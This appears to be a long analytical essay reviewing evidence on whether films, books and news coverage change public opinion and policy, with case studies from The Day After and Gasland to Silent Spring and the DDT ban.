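Books and films hold people's attention for longer than a news item, so they might persuade them more. The best-studied early example is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it when ABC broadcast it on November 20, 1983. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), the ABC executive Brandon Stoddard had the idea for the film after seeing *The China Syndrome*.

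Both sides in the debate over nuclear weapons expected the film to change public opinion. Supporters of a nuclear freeze, a halt to the buildup of nuclear arms, organized viewing parties and prepared discussion guides. Conservatives warned of hysteria. Doctors in one antinuclear group cleared their schedules for the next day to help distressed viewers, but the hotlines stayed mostly quiet.

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after that evening's broadcast of *The Day After*. They found that the film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war. They also found no sign of a new movement in messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan, whose policies the film's supporters hoped to change. The administration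 had worked to influence how people understood the film. Overpeck describes how Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after it ended and presented its message as the basis of existing American policy.

A poll by George Washington University likewise found that support for the freeze was the same after the broadcast as before. There may have been few people left to convince, since polls had put support as high as eight in ten by 1982.

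Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, concluded that these polls had missed much of the film's effect because they asked mainly about government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterward. The film and the controversy around it substantially affected how salient nuclear war was to people and how they felt about it. People thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and fewer wanted to. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially those who had watched the film.

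Feeling less able to influence events while intending to do more is odd, and a good reason not to use stated intentions to predict political pressure.

Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute to the film's enormous publicity. Comparing viewers with nonviewers would therefore have underestimated the total effect, since the debate about the film had reached both groups. Comparing everyone before and after could overestimate it, because other events in those weeks may have contributed. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner that September, and the United States was about to place new missiles in Europe.

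### Climate films and what viewers remember

Researchers have repeatedly studied films about climate change, partly because several reached large audiences within a few years. Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed British filmgoers who saw *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a disaster film about the abrupt start of a new ice age. Viewers became significantly more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, at least in the short term.

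Comparing well-informed people with everyone else can give a misleading picture of such effects. *An inconvenient truth?*, a study of Al Gore's 2006 documentary, describes an earlier survey in which people who knew more about global warming were less concerned about it and felt less responsible. Information might have reassured them, but the survey could not show whether knowledge influenced their attitudes or the reverse, so the study used an experiment.

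Few of these studies followed viewers for more than a month, but Howell followed viewers of *The Age of Stupid* (2009) for 15 months. The film mixes documentary footage with a fictional story about an old man in 2055 who asks why people did not stop climate change while they could. Its makers said they wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists. Howell, in *Lights, camera … action?*, surveyed people at an Edinburgh cinema immediately before and after they saw the film, and again about ten weeks later. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, surveyed them again in June 2010. The table shows what percentage of the 104 people who answered every survey agreed with each of four statements.

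| Statement | Before | Right after | Ten weeks | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I feel motivated to do something about climate change | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
| I can do something to stop it getting worse | 89.2 | 94.1 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| I do as much as I can | 66.0 | 52.0 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| It is worth lobbying politicians about it | 89.1 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 79.9 |

The film's clearest immediate effect was to make people feel they were doing too little. It also strengthened their motivation and their belief that they could help. These effects had faded by ten weeks, and after 15 months answers on these points were statistically indistinguishable from those before the film. Belief in lobbying politicians, the attitude closest to lawmaking, never rose and ended significantly lower than it began.

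Howell had no comparison group, so something other than the film may have caused that decline. The United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen took place between the last two surveys and could have discouraged people whether or not they had seen the film. Howell points out that the film may also have had a lasting benefit that the study could not detect, if concern would have fallen further without it.

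The audience was also unusually concerned about climate change. Before the film started, 86.5 percent already described themselves as very concerned, which left little room for their concern to grow. Of the 241 people who completed the first two surveys, the 104 who stayed in the study to the end were somewhat more engaged with the issue than those who dropped out. A less committed audience might have changed more, or might have forgotten the film sooner.

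Howell was able to compare some people's intentions with their later behavior. Twenty people had said that, because of the film, they would not fly on holiday in 2009. Nine of them flew anyway, almost exactly the number she would have expected if their intentions had made no difference. People who had other reasons for deciding not to fly were much more likely to keep to their decision.

Viewers' own accounts of the film's influence were also unreliable. In the final survey, many credited the film with habits that they had explained differently a year earlier. Legislators who recall years later that a book or broadcast inspired a bill may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

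Some evidence suggests longer effects. NAAEE, an association for environmental educators, summarizes a study in which college students' motivation to act on climate change rose over the eight weeks after they watched a documentary. It warns that current events or the students' surroundings may have contributed. Albert (2023), an environmental organization for the British screen industry, reviewed research on climate content and found that lasting changes in behavior are hard to ensure, though repeated exposure helps. Reformers may therefore get more from a series of stories than from one famous film.

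Audience figures can't replace studies like these. *The dilemma*, a page on the website of the 2020 social media documentary The Social Dilemma, reports that the film had 38 million viewers in four weeks. That figure measures how much attention the film got, but not whether it changed viewers' opinions.

### From a changed reader to a changed law

Researchers can randomly assign articles to individual readers, but those readers all live under the same laws, so the experiments can't test whether coverage changes regulation. King and colleagues came closest to overcoming this limit by assigning articles to particular weeks and studying the country as a whole. However, their study involved three additional articles and six days of posts, far less coverage and time than a legislature would need to act.

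An effect on readers may also change national opinion very little. Suppose one adult in ten reads a scandal story as damaging as the one Culpepper and colleagues used, and it raises each reader's support for regulation by 0.32 points. If nobody else is affected, average support in the country rises by 0.03 points, too little for most polls to detect. The total could be larger if readers talk to other people or the story leads to months of further coverage. The changes among people who never watched *The Day After* suggest that this can happen, but an experiment that isolates each reader cannot measure it.

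Public concern may also fade before a law passes. The Dutch law on senior officials' pay took 22 months from introduction to publication, longer than Howell followed her filmgoers and far longer than the effects she measured lasted. Brief concern might still be enough if it leads politicians to commit themselves publicly, or if new revelations keep reviving it.

A film can also influence policy by affecting a powerful official, even if it doesn't persuade the public. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy toward the Soviet Union. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable change in Reagan's foreign policy and notes that he still insisted on deploying the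 new missiles in Europe. The two accounts partly concern different periods, and Craig names the film as only one of several influences. A survey of a thousand viewers could not settle the matter because it would not measure the film's effect on Reagan.

Politicians may even act before public opinion moves. Culpepper and colleagues quote the political scientist V. O. Key, who thought officials worry most about "latent opinion," the views the public might express if roused. A legislator who sees a scandal on the front page may support a bill for fear of how angry voters could become, so the law could change while polls stayed flat.

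## Statistical studies of coverage, protest and official action

Researchers compare many towns, companies or months to see whether rules changed or hearings took place more often after heavy coverage. The coverage was not assigned at random, as it would be in an experiment. For example, a town that screens a documentary about gas drilling may already be preparing to fight the drillers.

### From *Gasland* to local fracking bans

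*Gasland* is Josh Fox's documentary about hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which companies extract gas from rock by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. In its best-known scenes, people who live near gas wells set fire to their tap water. HBO broadcast the film in June 2010, and it received an Oscar nomination early the next year. In an article for the environmental group Riverkeeper (2011), Fox quotes the president of a gas industry association as warning before the release that the film "could block our industry."

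*No Fracking Way!* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015) examined whether the film *Gasland* affected national attention to fracking and local laws on it. In June and July 2010, Americans searched Google for "Gasland" more often than for "fracking." More than half of the newspaper articles that mentioned fracking in June also mentioned the film. But the newspapers did not take up its main charge, that fracking pollutes drinking water. The word "water" fell from 2 percent of the words in their fracking articles in May to 1.1 percent in June, while its share on Twitter rose from 1.2 to 1.6 percent. These before-and-after comparisons cover a period when drilling was expanding quickly, so they can't show how much attention fracking would have received without the film.

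The local part of the study has a stronger design. It covers 3,322 cities in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, the four states over the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation. For every day from July 29, 2010, to May 31, 2013, the researchers recorded whether each city had an anti-fracking event, whether it adopted a ban, and whether anyone had recently screened *Gasland* within five miles, for a total of about 3.4 million city-days. Data on events came from an activist website's calendar, data on most of the bans from an advocacy organization's records, and data on screenings from Fox.

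Vasi and colleagues analyzed these records with hazard models, which estimate how quickly something happens and what speeds it up or slows it down. In such a model,

rate of events = baseline rate × e^(bx)

where x is 1 if there was a recent screening nearby and 0 if there wasn't, and b is the coefficient that the researchers estimate. They also adjusted for population, income, unemployment, votes for Barack Obama in 2008, gas wells nearby and the number of nonprofit organizations, among other things.

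In the two months after a screening, cities near it had about 45 percent more anti-fracking events than the model would otherwise predict (coefficient 0.375; e^0.375 ≈ 1.45). This estimate is imprecise, since the reported standard error is compatible with an increase of anywhere from 20 to 77 percent. Over four months, the increase was about 19 percent (coefficient 0.171). The four-month figure includes the first two months, so there was probably little or no increase in the third and fourth.

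The coefficient for the day of the screening itself, 2.669, implies a rate of events about 14 times as high. This figure may be partly circular, because the researchers counted any gathering to organize opposition to fracking, including a debate at a library, and may therefore have counted some of the screenings themselves.

#### Did organizers carry the effect?

Cities near more screenings were also quicker to ban fracking. The model uses the logarithm of screenings, so the coefficient of 0.634 means that roughly doubling them was associated with a 55 percent higher rate of adoption. When Vasi and colleagues added the number of anti-fracking events to the model, the coefficient for screenings fell to 0.511, or about 43 percent for a doubling, and was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Events strongly predicted bans. The researchers concluded that screenings influenced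 the law indirectly, by helping organizers mobilize residents, which in turn persuaded local officials.

It is plausible that screenings led to bans by prompting protest, but the statistical evidence for this is weak. If protest had accounted for the whole effect, the coefficient for screenings should have fallen close to zero once protest was included in the model, but it fell by only about a fifth. It lost statistical significance because it had been only moderately above the threshold before, and the published article reports no formal test of how much of the effect was due to protest. The remaining four-fifths might reflect viewers who spoke to council members privately, or towns that were going to ban fracking anyway. However, the event count treats a large march and a small library meeting alike, so it may miss part of the organizers' effect.

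Selection is a more serious problem. Fox and his associates started some screenings of *Gasland*, and residents who asked for a copy started others. Fox wrote in the Riverkeeper article that people in affected areas brought samples of their contaminated water to screenings, so at least some audiences were worried before the film began. Council members in New York and Pittsburgh also organized screenings, and presumably they didn't need the film to persuade them.

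The researchers tried to address this by matching cities that had screenings with similar cities that did not. In the matched sample, screenings still predicted more anti-fracking events over the next two months. But matching removes only differences that the researchers measured, such as income or population, so a town with an energetic organizer could still be matched with an otherwise identical town without one. If that organizer booked the film for March and a rally for April, the data would show a screening followed by a protest, even if she used the film only to attract an audience and would have held the rally anyway.

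Vasi and colleagues also excluded three ordinances that cities later repealed. More than 240 cities in the region adopted bans, so excluding three probably made little difference to the estimates. But the study therefore covers only bans that survived, and we can't learn from it how often a ban inspired by a burst of activism is later repealed.

Local bans also do not show which way regulation as a whole was moving. According to Dausendschön's *Fracking Expertise*, Pennsylvania changed its state law in 2012, in the middle of the study period, to expand opportunities for fracking. New York had a statewide moratorium, so a town there that banned fracking was forbidding something the state had already suspended. Hart Energy, a trade publication, reports that New York made its ban permanent in 2015 after worries about water contamination and earthquakes. The number of wells nearby did not significantly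 predict which cities adopted bans. Larger and richer cities with many nonprofits were more likely to adopt them, as were cities whose neighbors already had. Some cities may therefore have given up little by banning fracking, because nobody was about to drill there.

The film was unusually successful. Vasi and colleagues note that filmmakers release hundreds of political documentaries a year and that most provoke little discussion or activism. Their results suggest what a popular film can do when organizers use it, but are little help in estimating how likely a new documentary is to become popular.

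### Bad press and the rules of social media companies

Companies also write rules, which they can change without a vote. Researchers based mostly at the University of Zurich tested whether Facebook, Twitter and YouTube changed their rules more often after negative news coverage. They collected articles that 26 American and British outlets published between 2005 and 2021, and kept 19,560 that were about the companies themselves rather than only about events on their platforms. Software trained on hand-labeled examples classified about a third of the articles as negative. The researchers then compared the timing of this coverage with that of 252 changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines. Facebook made 126 of the changes, Twitter 90 and YouTube 36.

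One study assumed that criticism of a company accumulates until the company changes a rule, when the count returns to zero. Each additional unit of accumulated negative coverage was associated with a 6 percent higher rate of rule changes. The association was strongest in the first three months after the previous change and disappeared after about 32 weeks. It did not depend on how profitable the company was.

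The researchers checked whether rule changes predicted more negative coverage one to four weeks later, and they did not. This makes one form of reverse causation, in which rule changes lead to bad press, less likely. A common cause could still explain both, such as a harmful incident that reporters criticize and company staff would have responded to even without the coverage. The researchers say their data can't establish causation.

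Some other results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that public pressure drives rule changes. Reports of government action against a platform were associated with *fewer* rule changes, as were recent changes by its competitors. Criticism of a company's policies had no larger effect than criticism on other subjects, although one would expect a company to revise its rules mainly in response to complaints about them.

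The study also did not examine the content of the changes. A new privacy policy counts as a change whether it protects users better or lets the company collect more data. The evidence therefore suggests that bad press tends to precede changes, but does not show whether those changes address the criticism. Companies can also undo such rules quickly. In October 2020 Facebook announced that it would stop running political advertisements indefinitely after the American election, and it reversed the decision the following March.

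### When more people join a technical debate

Many rules for the internet come from expert bodies that most people have never heard of, such as the World Wide Web Consortium and the Internet Engineering Task Force. Companies are not legally required to follow the technical standards these bodies issue, but software that ignores them may not work with other software. If publicity can influence such bodies, the theory of quiet politics predicts that industry will lose some of its control.

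In *The politicisation of internet privacy regulation*, Antoine (2023) tested the beginning of that process. She collected 2,100 news articles on 20 privacy standards and guidelines, and built an index of how politicized each standard or guideline was in each year. The index combines the share of all news articles that mentioned it, the number of organizations and other participants in the debate, and how varied those participants were.

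To measure variety, she sorted participants into ten types, including technology companies, governments and civil society groups. The score is

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀²)

where each p is the share of participants belonging to one type. If eight of ten participants are technology companies and two are civil society groups, D is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. If the ten are spread evenly over five types, D rises to 0.8.

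After a focusing event, the index was 1.3 higher on average. Antoine standardized the three measures before combining them, so this increase could come from each rising by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. The effect faded with time, as Downs would expect. When she tested her three events separately, the September 11 attacks and Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance had statistically significant effects, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal did not. Her data end in 2019, a year after that scandal, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect.

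This study is less conclusive than it looks from the number of articles, because they describe the aftermath of only three events. Other changes in the same years could also have contributed. Antoine adjusted for the spread of internet use, new privacy laws and other trends, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

Attention also remained low, with each standard appearing on average in less than 0.08 percent of the articles in the database. Technology and communication companies together still made up between 75 and 95 percent of the participants, although their dominance declined in the last decade of the study. Antoine measured who took part in public debate, so her results don't show whether privacy groups that appeared in more articles changed the text of the standards. She cites research that finds corporate interests still dominate the decisions of these bodies.

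### Media storms and congressional hearings

Baumgartner and Jones argue that officials can attend to only a few problems at a time. If so, officials may ignore a gradual increase in coverage but react strongly to a sudden one. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on the US Congress in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*. They compared 31,034 front-page *New York Times* stories with 15,435 congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006, sorting both into 16 domestic topics such as health and energy.

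The study counted coverage of a subject as a media storm only if it grew by at least 150 percent over the previous week, filled at least a fifth of the front page, and stayed high for at least a week. Sixty-one cases in the United States qualified, including coverage of Hurricane Katrina and the Columbine school shooting.

In three-month periods without a media storm, an increase of one percentage point in a topic's share of the front page was associated with an increase of 0.26 points in its share of congressional hearings. The associated increase was about 0.39 points when a storm occurred in one of the months and about 0.53 points when storms occurred in two. Walgrave and colleagues conclude that once coverage passes a threshold, each additional story has more influence on Congress.

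This result is easy to misread as showing that a sudden storm always produces more hearings than the same amount of coverage spread out evenly. The model also contains a negative term for the storm itself, of −2.40 points. Combining the two terms, a topic with one storm month gets more hearings than an equally covered topic without a storm only if

0.134 × share of the front page > 2.40

which requires a share of about 18 percent, averaged over three months. The average topic had about 3 percent. At a 10 percent share, the model predicts slightly *fewer* hearings with a storm than without one. At 30 percent, it predicts more. The additional influence therefore belongs mainly to enormous stories that last well beyond the week required by the definition.

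Coverage also explains only a small part of when Congress holds hearings. The full model, which includes past hearings and public concern as well as coverage, accounts for about 5 percent of the month-to-month variation in hearings within topics. A newspaper campaign may make a hearing more likely, but most changes in the hearing schedule have other causes.

### Which came first, the coverage or the action?

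If journalists follow officials, as Bennett's indexing theory holds, studies of timing face a problem of reverse causation, because official action produces the coverage that seems to have prompted it. For example, a minister might tell reporters in March about a bill she plans to introduce in May. Articles appear in April, so coverage precedes action in the data. The usual remedy is to compare each month's bills with the previous month's coverage, but this does not help when reporters already knew about the bill.

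Walgrave and colleagues searched the news for announcements of planned hearings and found almost none, so reports of the schedule were probably not driving their results. They also ran a Granger test, which measures whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond those based on the second series' own past. Coverage and hearings each helped to predict the other, but coverage appeared to predict hearings more strongly than the reverse.

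A Granger test can show whether coverage came before official action, but it can't separate the influence of the news from the influence of the events reported. Hurricane Katrina would have filled front pages and led to hearings even if no member of Congress had read a newspaper. Walgrave and colleagues accept this limitation and treat coverage as a source of information about the world, without claiming that it had an independent effect.

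Sometimes it is unclear whether journalists or politicians led, because they were working together. *Political Agenda Setting in the Hybrid Media System* (Langer and Gruber, 2020) reconstructs a British immigration scandal in detail. The government had been treating lawful, long-settled residents as illegal immigrants because they lacked documents. Many of these residents, who became known as the Windrush generation, had come from the Caribbean as children or young adults. Charities and Caribbean diplomats warned the government for years without result. In October 2017 a charity alerted *Guardian* reporter Amelia Gentleman, who began publishing regular stories about individual victims that November.

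For months, few other outlets followed. Then, in the spring of 2018, petitions gathered hundreds of thousands of signatures, and members of Parliament raised the case of a man the health service had refused free cancer treatment. Coverage increased sharply. By April 16, 140 members had signed a letter to the prime minister, and the home secretary apologized that day. She resigned two weeks later, and the government partially reversed its policy.

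A monthly dataset would record a media storm and an official response in the same month, but not that politicians had helped create the storm. Langer and Gruber still think the established press was crucial, because it kept up the pressure once it finally took an interest. The media did more than follow officials in this case, but it would also be wrong to treat them as a separate cause that acted on politics.

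### Why hearings respond more readily than statutes

Studies of publicity find clearer effects on debates and hearings than on laws. One reason is that a hearing is much easier to arrange. A member of Congress has to persuade a committee chair, find a date and give a week's notice. A statute needs majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature, and opponents can stop it at many points. Local councils have fewer such obstacles, which may help explain why the *Gasland* study found a connection between the film and enacted bans.

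Politicians can also talk about a problem instead of solving it. A politician who gives an angry speech about a company appears responsive to voters without imposing costs on anyone. If many hearings serve this purpose, a large increase in hearings may produce very few additional laws.

A real effect on laws is harder to detect than one on hearings. Suppose publicity raises the chance that an issue gets a hearing from 20 to 40 percent, and one hearing in ten leads to a law. Among 100 issues, publicity would produce 20 more hearings but only two more laws. A researcher would easily notice the extra hearings, but the two extra laws could be due to chance, and they might pass years later, when they are hard to trace to the original coverage.

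The strongest statistical challenge to the idea that publicity changes enacted policy comes from *What's the issue?*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University (Romeijn, 2020). Romeijn, Anne Rasmussen and Dimiter Toshkov studied four Swedish proposals over periods of 10 to 16 years: phasing out nuclear power, introducing a six-hour working day, selling alcohol in supermarkets and cutting alcohol taxes. They used polls on each proposal, parliamentary documents and 2,219 articles from two national newspapers, in which they found 401 statements by unions, companies, scientists and other advocates.

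Parliament paid more attention to a proposal in the year after public support for it was high. For proposals to change existing policy, the predicted number of parliamentary documents more than doubled between the lowest and highest levels of support, though the relationship was statistically weak in some versions of the analysis. The number of newspaper statements by advocates made no detectable difference.

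Neither public opinion nor advocacy seemed to drive changes in policy. In most years more Swedes favored a six-hour workday than opposed it, and most advocates who spoke about it in newspapers also supported it, but the government never introduced it. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, support for a nuclear phase-out grew and parliament discussed the subject more, but it took no steps toward a phase-out.

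The only policy change in the data that matched a proposal in the polls was the government's 2004 decision to close the second reactor at the Barsebäck nuclear plant. At the time, public opinion and most advocates quoted in the newspapers opposed a phase-out, but the governing party and its partners kept to an energy agreement they had made years earlier. Romeijn also found that the formal decision poorly reflected what happened in practice. The plant's owner obtained generous compensation, and the same government let other nuclear plants increase their output, which largely offset the closure.

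These findings deserve considerable weight because Sweden should be a good place to find politicians responding to the public. But the statistical analysis has only 47 observations, each covering one issue in one year, and only one matching policy change, so it could have missed all but a very large effect. Romeijn and the co-authors also counted what advocates said in newspapers, which doesn't measure the total amount of coverage or the shock of a scandal or a popular film. The case histories are more persuasive than the regression. They show that a proposal can be popular, receive favorable publicity and come up repeatedly in parliament for more than a decade without becoming law.

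## Pesticides: Silent Spring and the Alar broadcast

*Silent Spring* was published in September 1962, and general use of DDT became illegal in the United States at the end of 1972. Officials left a detailed record of the ten years in between, so it is possible to separate the book's effects from those of other causes. A 1989 television report on Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, is a useful comparison because the manufacturer stopped selling Alar about three months after the broadcast.

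### From the book to the ban

Carson was a biologist and a best-selling writer about the sea. She argued that synthetic pesticides were killing wildlife and accumulating in people's bodies, often without their knowledge. DDT, the best known of these pesticides, was cheap and kept working long after spraying, but this persistence also let it build up in the food chain.

*Rhetoric and Response* (Mart, 2010) describes the official attention *Silent Spring* received before it was published. *The New Yorker* ran excerpts in June 1962, and by mid-August four members of Congress had read passages into the congressional record. The excerpts led President Kennedy to ask his science advisers to investigate Carson's claims, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*. When a reporter asked him on August 29 whether he had told government departments to look more closely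 at pesticides, he said they already were, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book."

On April 3, 1963, CBS broadcast a program about *Silent Spring* to between 10 and 15 million people, many of whom had not read the book. The next day Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings on pollution that would include pesticides. Kennedy's advisers published their report on May 15, the hearings opened on May 16, and Carson testified on June 4. The advisers recommended working toward an end to persistent toxic pesticides, but they assumed that modern farming needed chemicals.

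The industry had started campaigning against *Silent Spring* before it was published. Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* describes how the pesticide maker Velsicol threatened to sue Carson's publisher for libel, and how a trade association spent $25,000 on advertisements, pamphlets and letters to newspapers. Monsanto published a parody about a world starving without pesticides. Some of this effort may have backfired. The industry's spokesman on the CBS program warned of a return to the Dark Ages, and Carson's biographer Linda Lear thought he looked "wild-eyed" beside her.

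Congress did pass some modest legislation quickly. Until then, a company could keep selling a pesticide "under protest" after the Department of Agriculture had refused to register it. Ribicoff attacked the practice during the week of Carson's testimony, and Congress soon abolished it. Only seven products were on sale under protest at the time.

DDT itself took much longer. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), written by the Environmental Protection Agency for a congressional committee, records the main steps:

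- From November 1967 to April 1969, the Department of Agriculture canceled DDT's registration for use against house flies and roaches and on the foliage of more than 17 crops. It canceled many more uses in August 1970, including those on 50 food crops.
- In December 1970 the new EPA took over most federal regulation of pesticides.
- In January 1971, under a court order won by the Environmental Defense Fund, the EPA gave notice that it intended to cancel all remaining uses.
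- After a hearing with 125 expert witnesses and 9,312 pages of transcript, EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus canceled the remaining crop uses on June 14, 1972. The order took effect on December 31.
- In October 1972 Congress passed the Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act, which gave the EPA stronger powers over pesticides generally.
- In December 1973 a federal appeals court upheld the ban.

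Ruckelshaus banned DDT under existing powers four months before the new pesticide statute passed, though popular accounts often conflate the ban with the statute. Until then, the obstacle had been the government's unwillingness to use those powers.

### Was the book necessary?

American use of DDT peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959, three years before *Silent Spring* was published, which weakens the popular story of the book's influence. By the early 1970s, use had fallen to just under 12 million pounds, so 85 percent of the decline came before the ban. EPA attributes the fall to growing resistance among insects, better alternative pesticides, public concern about side effects and government restrictions. The book may have contributed to the last two, but it can't explain why the decline began. There is also little sign that the decline suddenly sped up after 1962, since EPA's *DDT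 Ban Takes Effect* (1972) describes it as steady from the peak.

Public opposition also began before *Silent Spring*. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture started spraying huge areas with DDT against the gypsy moth and with two chemicals more toxic than DDT against the fire ant. Fish and birds died, farmers and conservationists protested, and in 1958 a group of Long Island residents sued to stop the spraying. The following year, officials found a weed killer that causes cancer on part of the cranberry crop, and shoppers boycotted cranberries just before Thanksgiving. The Department of Agriculture reduced its own DDT spraying from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967. Mart quotes a January 1963 *Consumer Reports* article that found little new in Carson's book, except that it brought scattered technical material to the general public.

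Other pressures grew from the late 1960s. Oil from a blown-out well fouled the coast at Santa Barbara, the Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland, and the first Earth Day, in April 1970, put great pressure on politicians to act. From 1967 the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups went to court over DDT. Carson's readers may have joined these groups and attended Earth Day, so a historian who treats the environmental movement as a separate cause could underestimate the book's influence. But opponents of spraying had already gone to court, in the Long Island suit, before Carson published anything on the subject.

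The documents connect the book much more closely to the events of 1963 than to the ban. Kennedy's remark is close to direct evidence that the book prompted the advisers' inquiry, although he also said that officials were already examining the problem. The documents link the ban to the Environmental Defense Fund's lawsuit. Even after the court order, the EPA refused in March 1971 to suspend sales while the case went on, saying it lacked evidence of an imminent hazard. *Early history of EPA* (2015) says the eventual decision showed how public pressure could affect the agency, and that it suited Ruckelshaus's wish to give the EPA an activist image. Several states had banned DDT by then, which presumably made the decision less risky for him. But by 1972 public pressure had many sources besides the book, which was then ten years old.

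The ban does fit one of the two main recommendations in Carson's Senate testimony, which was to reduce and eventually eliminate persistent pesticides. The other was strict control of aerial spraying. She also asked for an independent department, staffed by scientists without industry ties, to settle disputes over pesticides. The EPA was not quite that, but it took over pesticide regulation from a department whose main clients were farmers, which is the kind of change in venue that Baumgartner and Jones consider decisive. The replacements for DDT matched her views less well, since she favored biological methods and farmers mostly bought other chemicals.

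Comparing the chemicals in *Silent Spring* is more informative than comparing countries with and without the book, because publishers soon translated it into the languages of the industrialized world. Carson condemned both the chlorinated hydrocarbons, which include DDT, and the organophosphates, a group of insecticides that attack the nervous system. The EPA eventually banned or severely restricted the six chlorinated hydrocarbons that the Environment & Society Portal lists as the book's targets, while the use of organophosphates grew. The book publicized the dangers of both groups to the same readers, so publicity alone was not enough to get a chemical banned. It also mattered whether insects had become resistant, whether a substitute was available and whether someone had a strong case to bring to court.

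Carson probably deserves much of the credit for the federal inquiry and hearings of 1963, at least for their timing and prominence. Her contribution to the DDT ban is harder to judge. DDT use was falling fast, states were acting and lawyers were suing, so some national restriction by the mid-1970s seems likely even without *Silent Spring*, though a complete ban on crop use in 1972 is less certain.

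### What the ten-year gap implies

In the experiments on films and articles, the effects on audiences mostly faded within weeks or months. If *Silent Spring* helped bring about a ban almost ten years later, it must have done so through something that lasted longer than its readers' alarm.

Four government committees examined DDT between 1963 and 1969, and all four recommended phasing it out. Each report made it harder to dismiss the case against DDT as the opinion of one popular writer. Officials also changed their positions. Agriculture Secretary Orville Freeman had strongly defended pesticides before Ribicoff's committee in 1963, but in April 1964, the day after Carson died, he told the same senators that the nation must quickly find alternatives to toxic pesticides.

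The delay also meant that a ban would hurt far fewer farmers and manufacturers than it would have in 1963. By 1970–72, more than 80 percent of the remaining DDT went on cotton, and only one American company still made the basic chemical. The smaller industry still fought hard, and 31 companies that mixed DDT products requested the hearing that delayed the final order. But Ruckelshaus's ban completed a retreat from DDT that had been under way for 13 years.

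### What lasted, and what replaced DDT

The ban survived early requests for exceptions. In 1973 and 1974 the EPA temporarily allowed DDT against a weevil that damages peas and a moth that was damaging forests in the Northwest. But in 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds of DDT on cotton, and it has kept its authority over pesticides ever since.

The reform looks much weaker when measured by total pesticide use. Sales rose by more than 16 percent in 1962, the year the book came out, and Mart reports that farm use had doubled by 1994. She attributes this partly to how Carson and her supporters presented the argument. They expected critics to attack her as a crank, so they stressed that she opposed only the "indiscriminate" use of pesticides. This won over cautious readers, but it also implied that pesticides could be used responsibly. Mart adds in a later essay, *Learning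 to Love (or Hate?) Pesticides in the USA*, that debate in the 1960s narrowed to DDT and then its relatives, and left out the wider farming system.

Economics may be the better explanation. In *Why Pesticides Received Extensive Use in America*, MacIntyre (1987) lists twelve factors that encouraged farmers to use chemicals, including intense competition, single-crop farming and shoppers' preference for unblemished food. MacIntyre cites an estimate that a dollar spent on pest control returned about four dollars in crops. A more radical book probably would not have changed these incentives, and Mart concedes that the public might have dismissed one.

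Weight is also a poor measure of harm. A pound of one pesticide can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, and much of the growth was in weed killers, not insecticides. So the doubling of farm use doesn't show that the ban failed to protect birds, and a drop would not have shown that farmworkers were safer.

For farmworkers, the more important change was the switch to organophosphates, many of which are far more acutely poisonous than DDT. Before the ban took effect, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture set up Project Safeguard to teach farmers how to handle what the EPA called "highly toxic organophosphate substitutes." Mart quotes the historian Thomas Dunlap, who concluded that neither *Silent Spring* nor the controversy around it significantly changed pesticide use and regulation. Dunlap understates the change in regulation, given the ban and the 1972 statute, but he is right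 that the replacements were mostly other chemicals, "sometimes more toxic than DDT."

Half a century later, regulators are still dealing with those replacements. One is chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate that scientists have linked to harm in children's developing nervous systems. According to a history compiled by the Center for Agricultural and Shale Law, two environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and Pesticide Action Network North America, petitioned the EPA in September 2007 to end the use of chlorpyrifos. The agency missed several deadlines, and in 2015 a federal appeals court called the delay "egregious." The EPA then proposed to revoke all tolerances for chlorpyrifos, the legal limits on food residues that a pesticide must have before growers can use it on food crops. It reversed itself in 2017, then revoked the tolerances in August 2021 under another court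 order. Two years later a different appeals court overturned the revocation.

In December 2024, EPA (2024) proposed to keep the chlorpyrifos tolerances for 11 crops, including apples, wheat and soybeans, and revoke the rest. It estimated that this could cut chlorpyrifos use by 70 percent from past levels. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Chlorpyrifos* lists five states that prohibit it, including California and New York, and gives 2026 as the target for the agency's next interim decision. Cotton growers, who used most of the last DDT, still use other organophosphates, including dicrotophos, on which EPA (2025) released an interim decision in April 2025.

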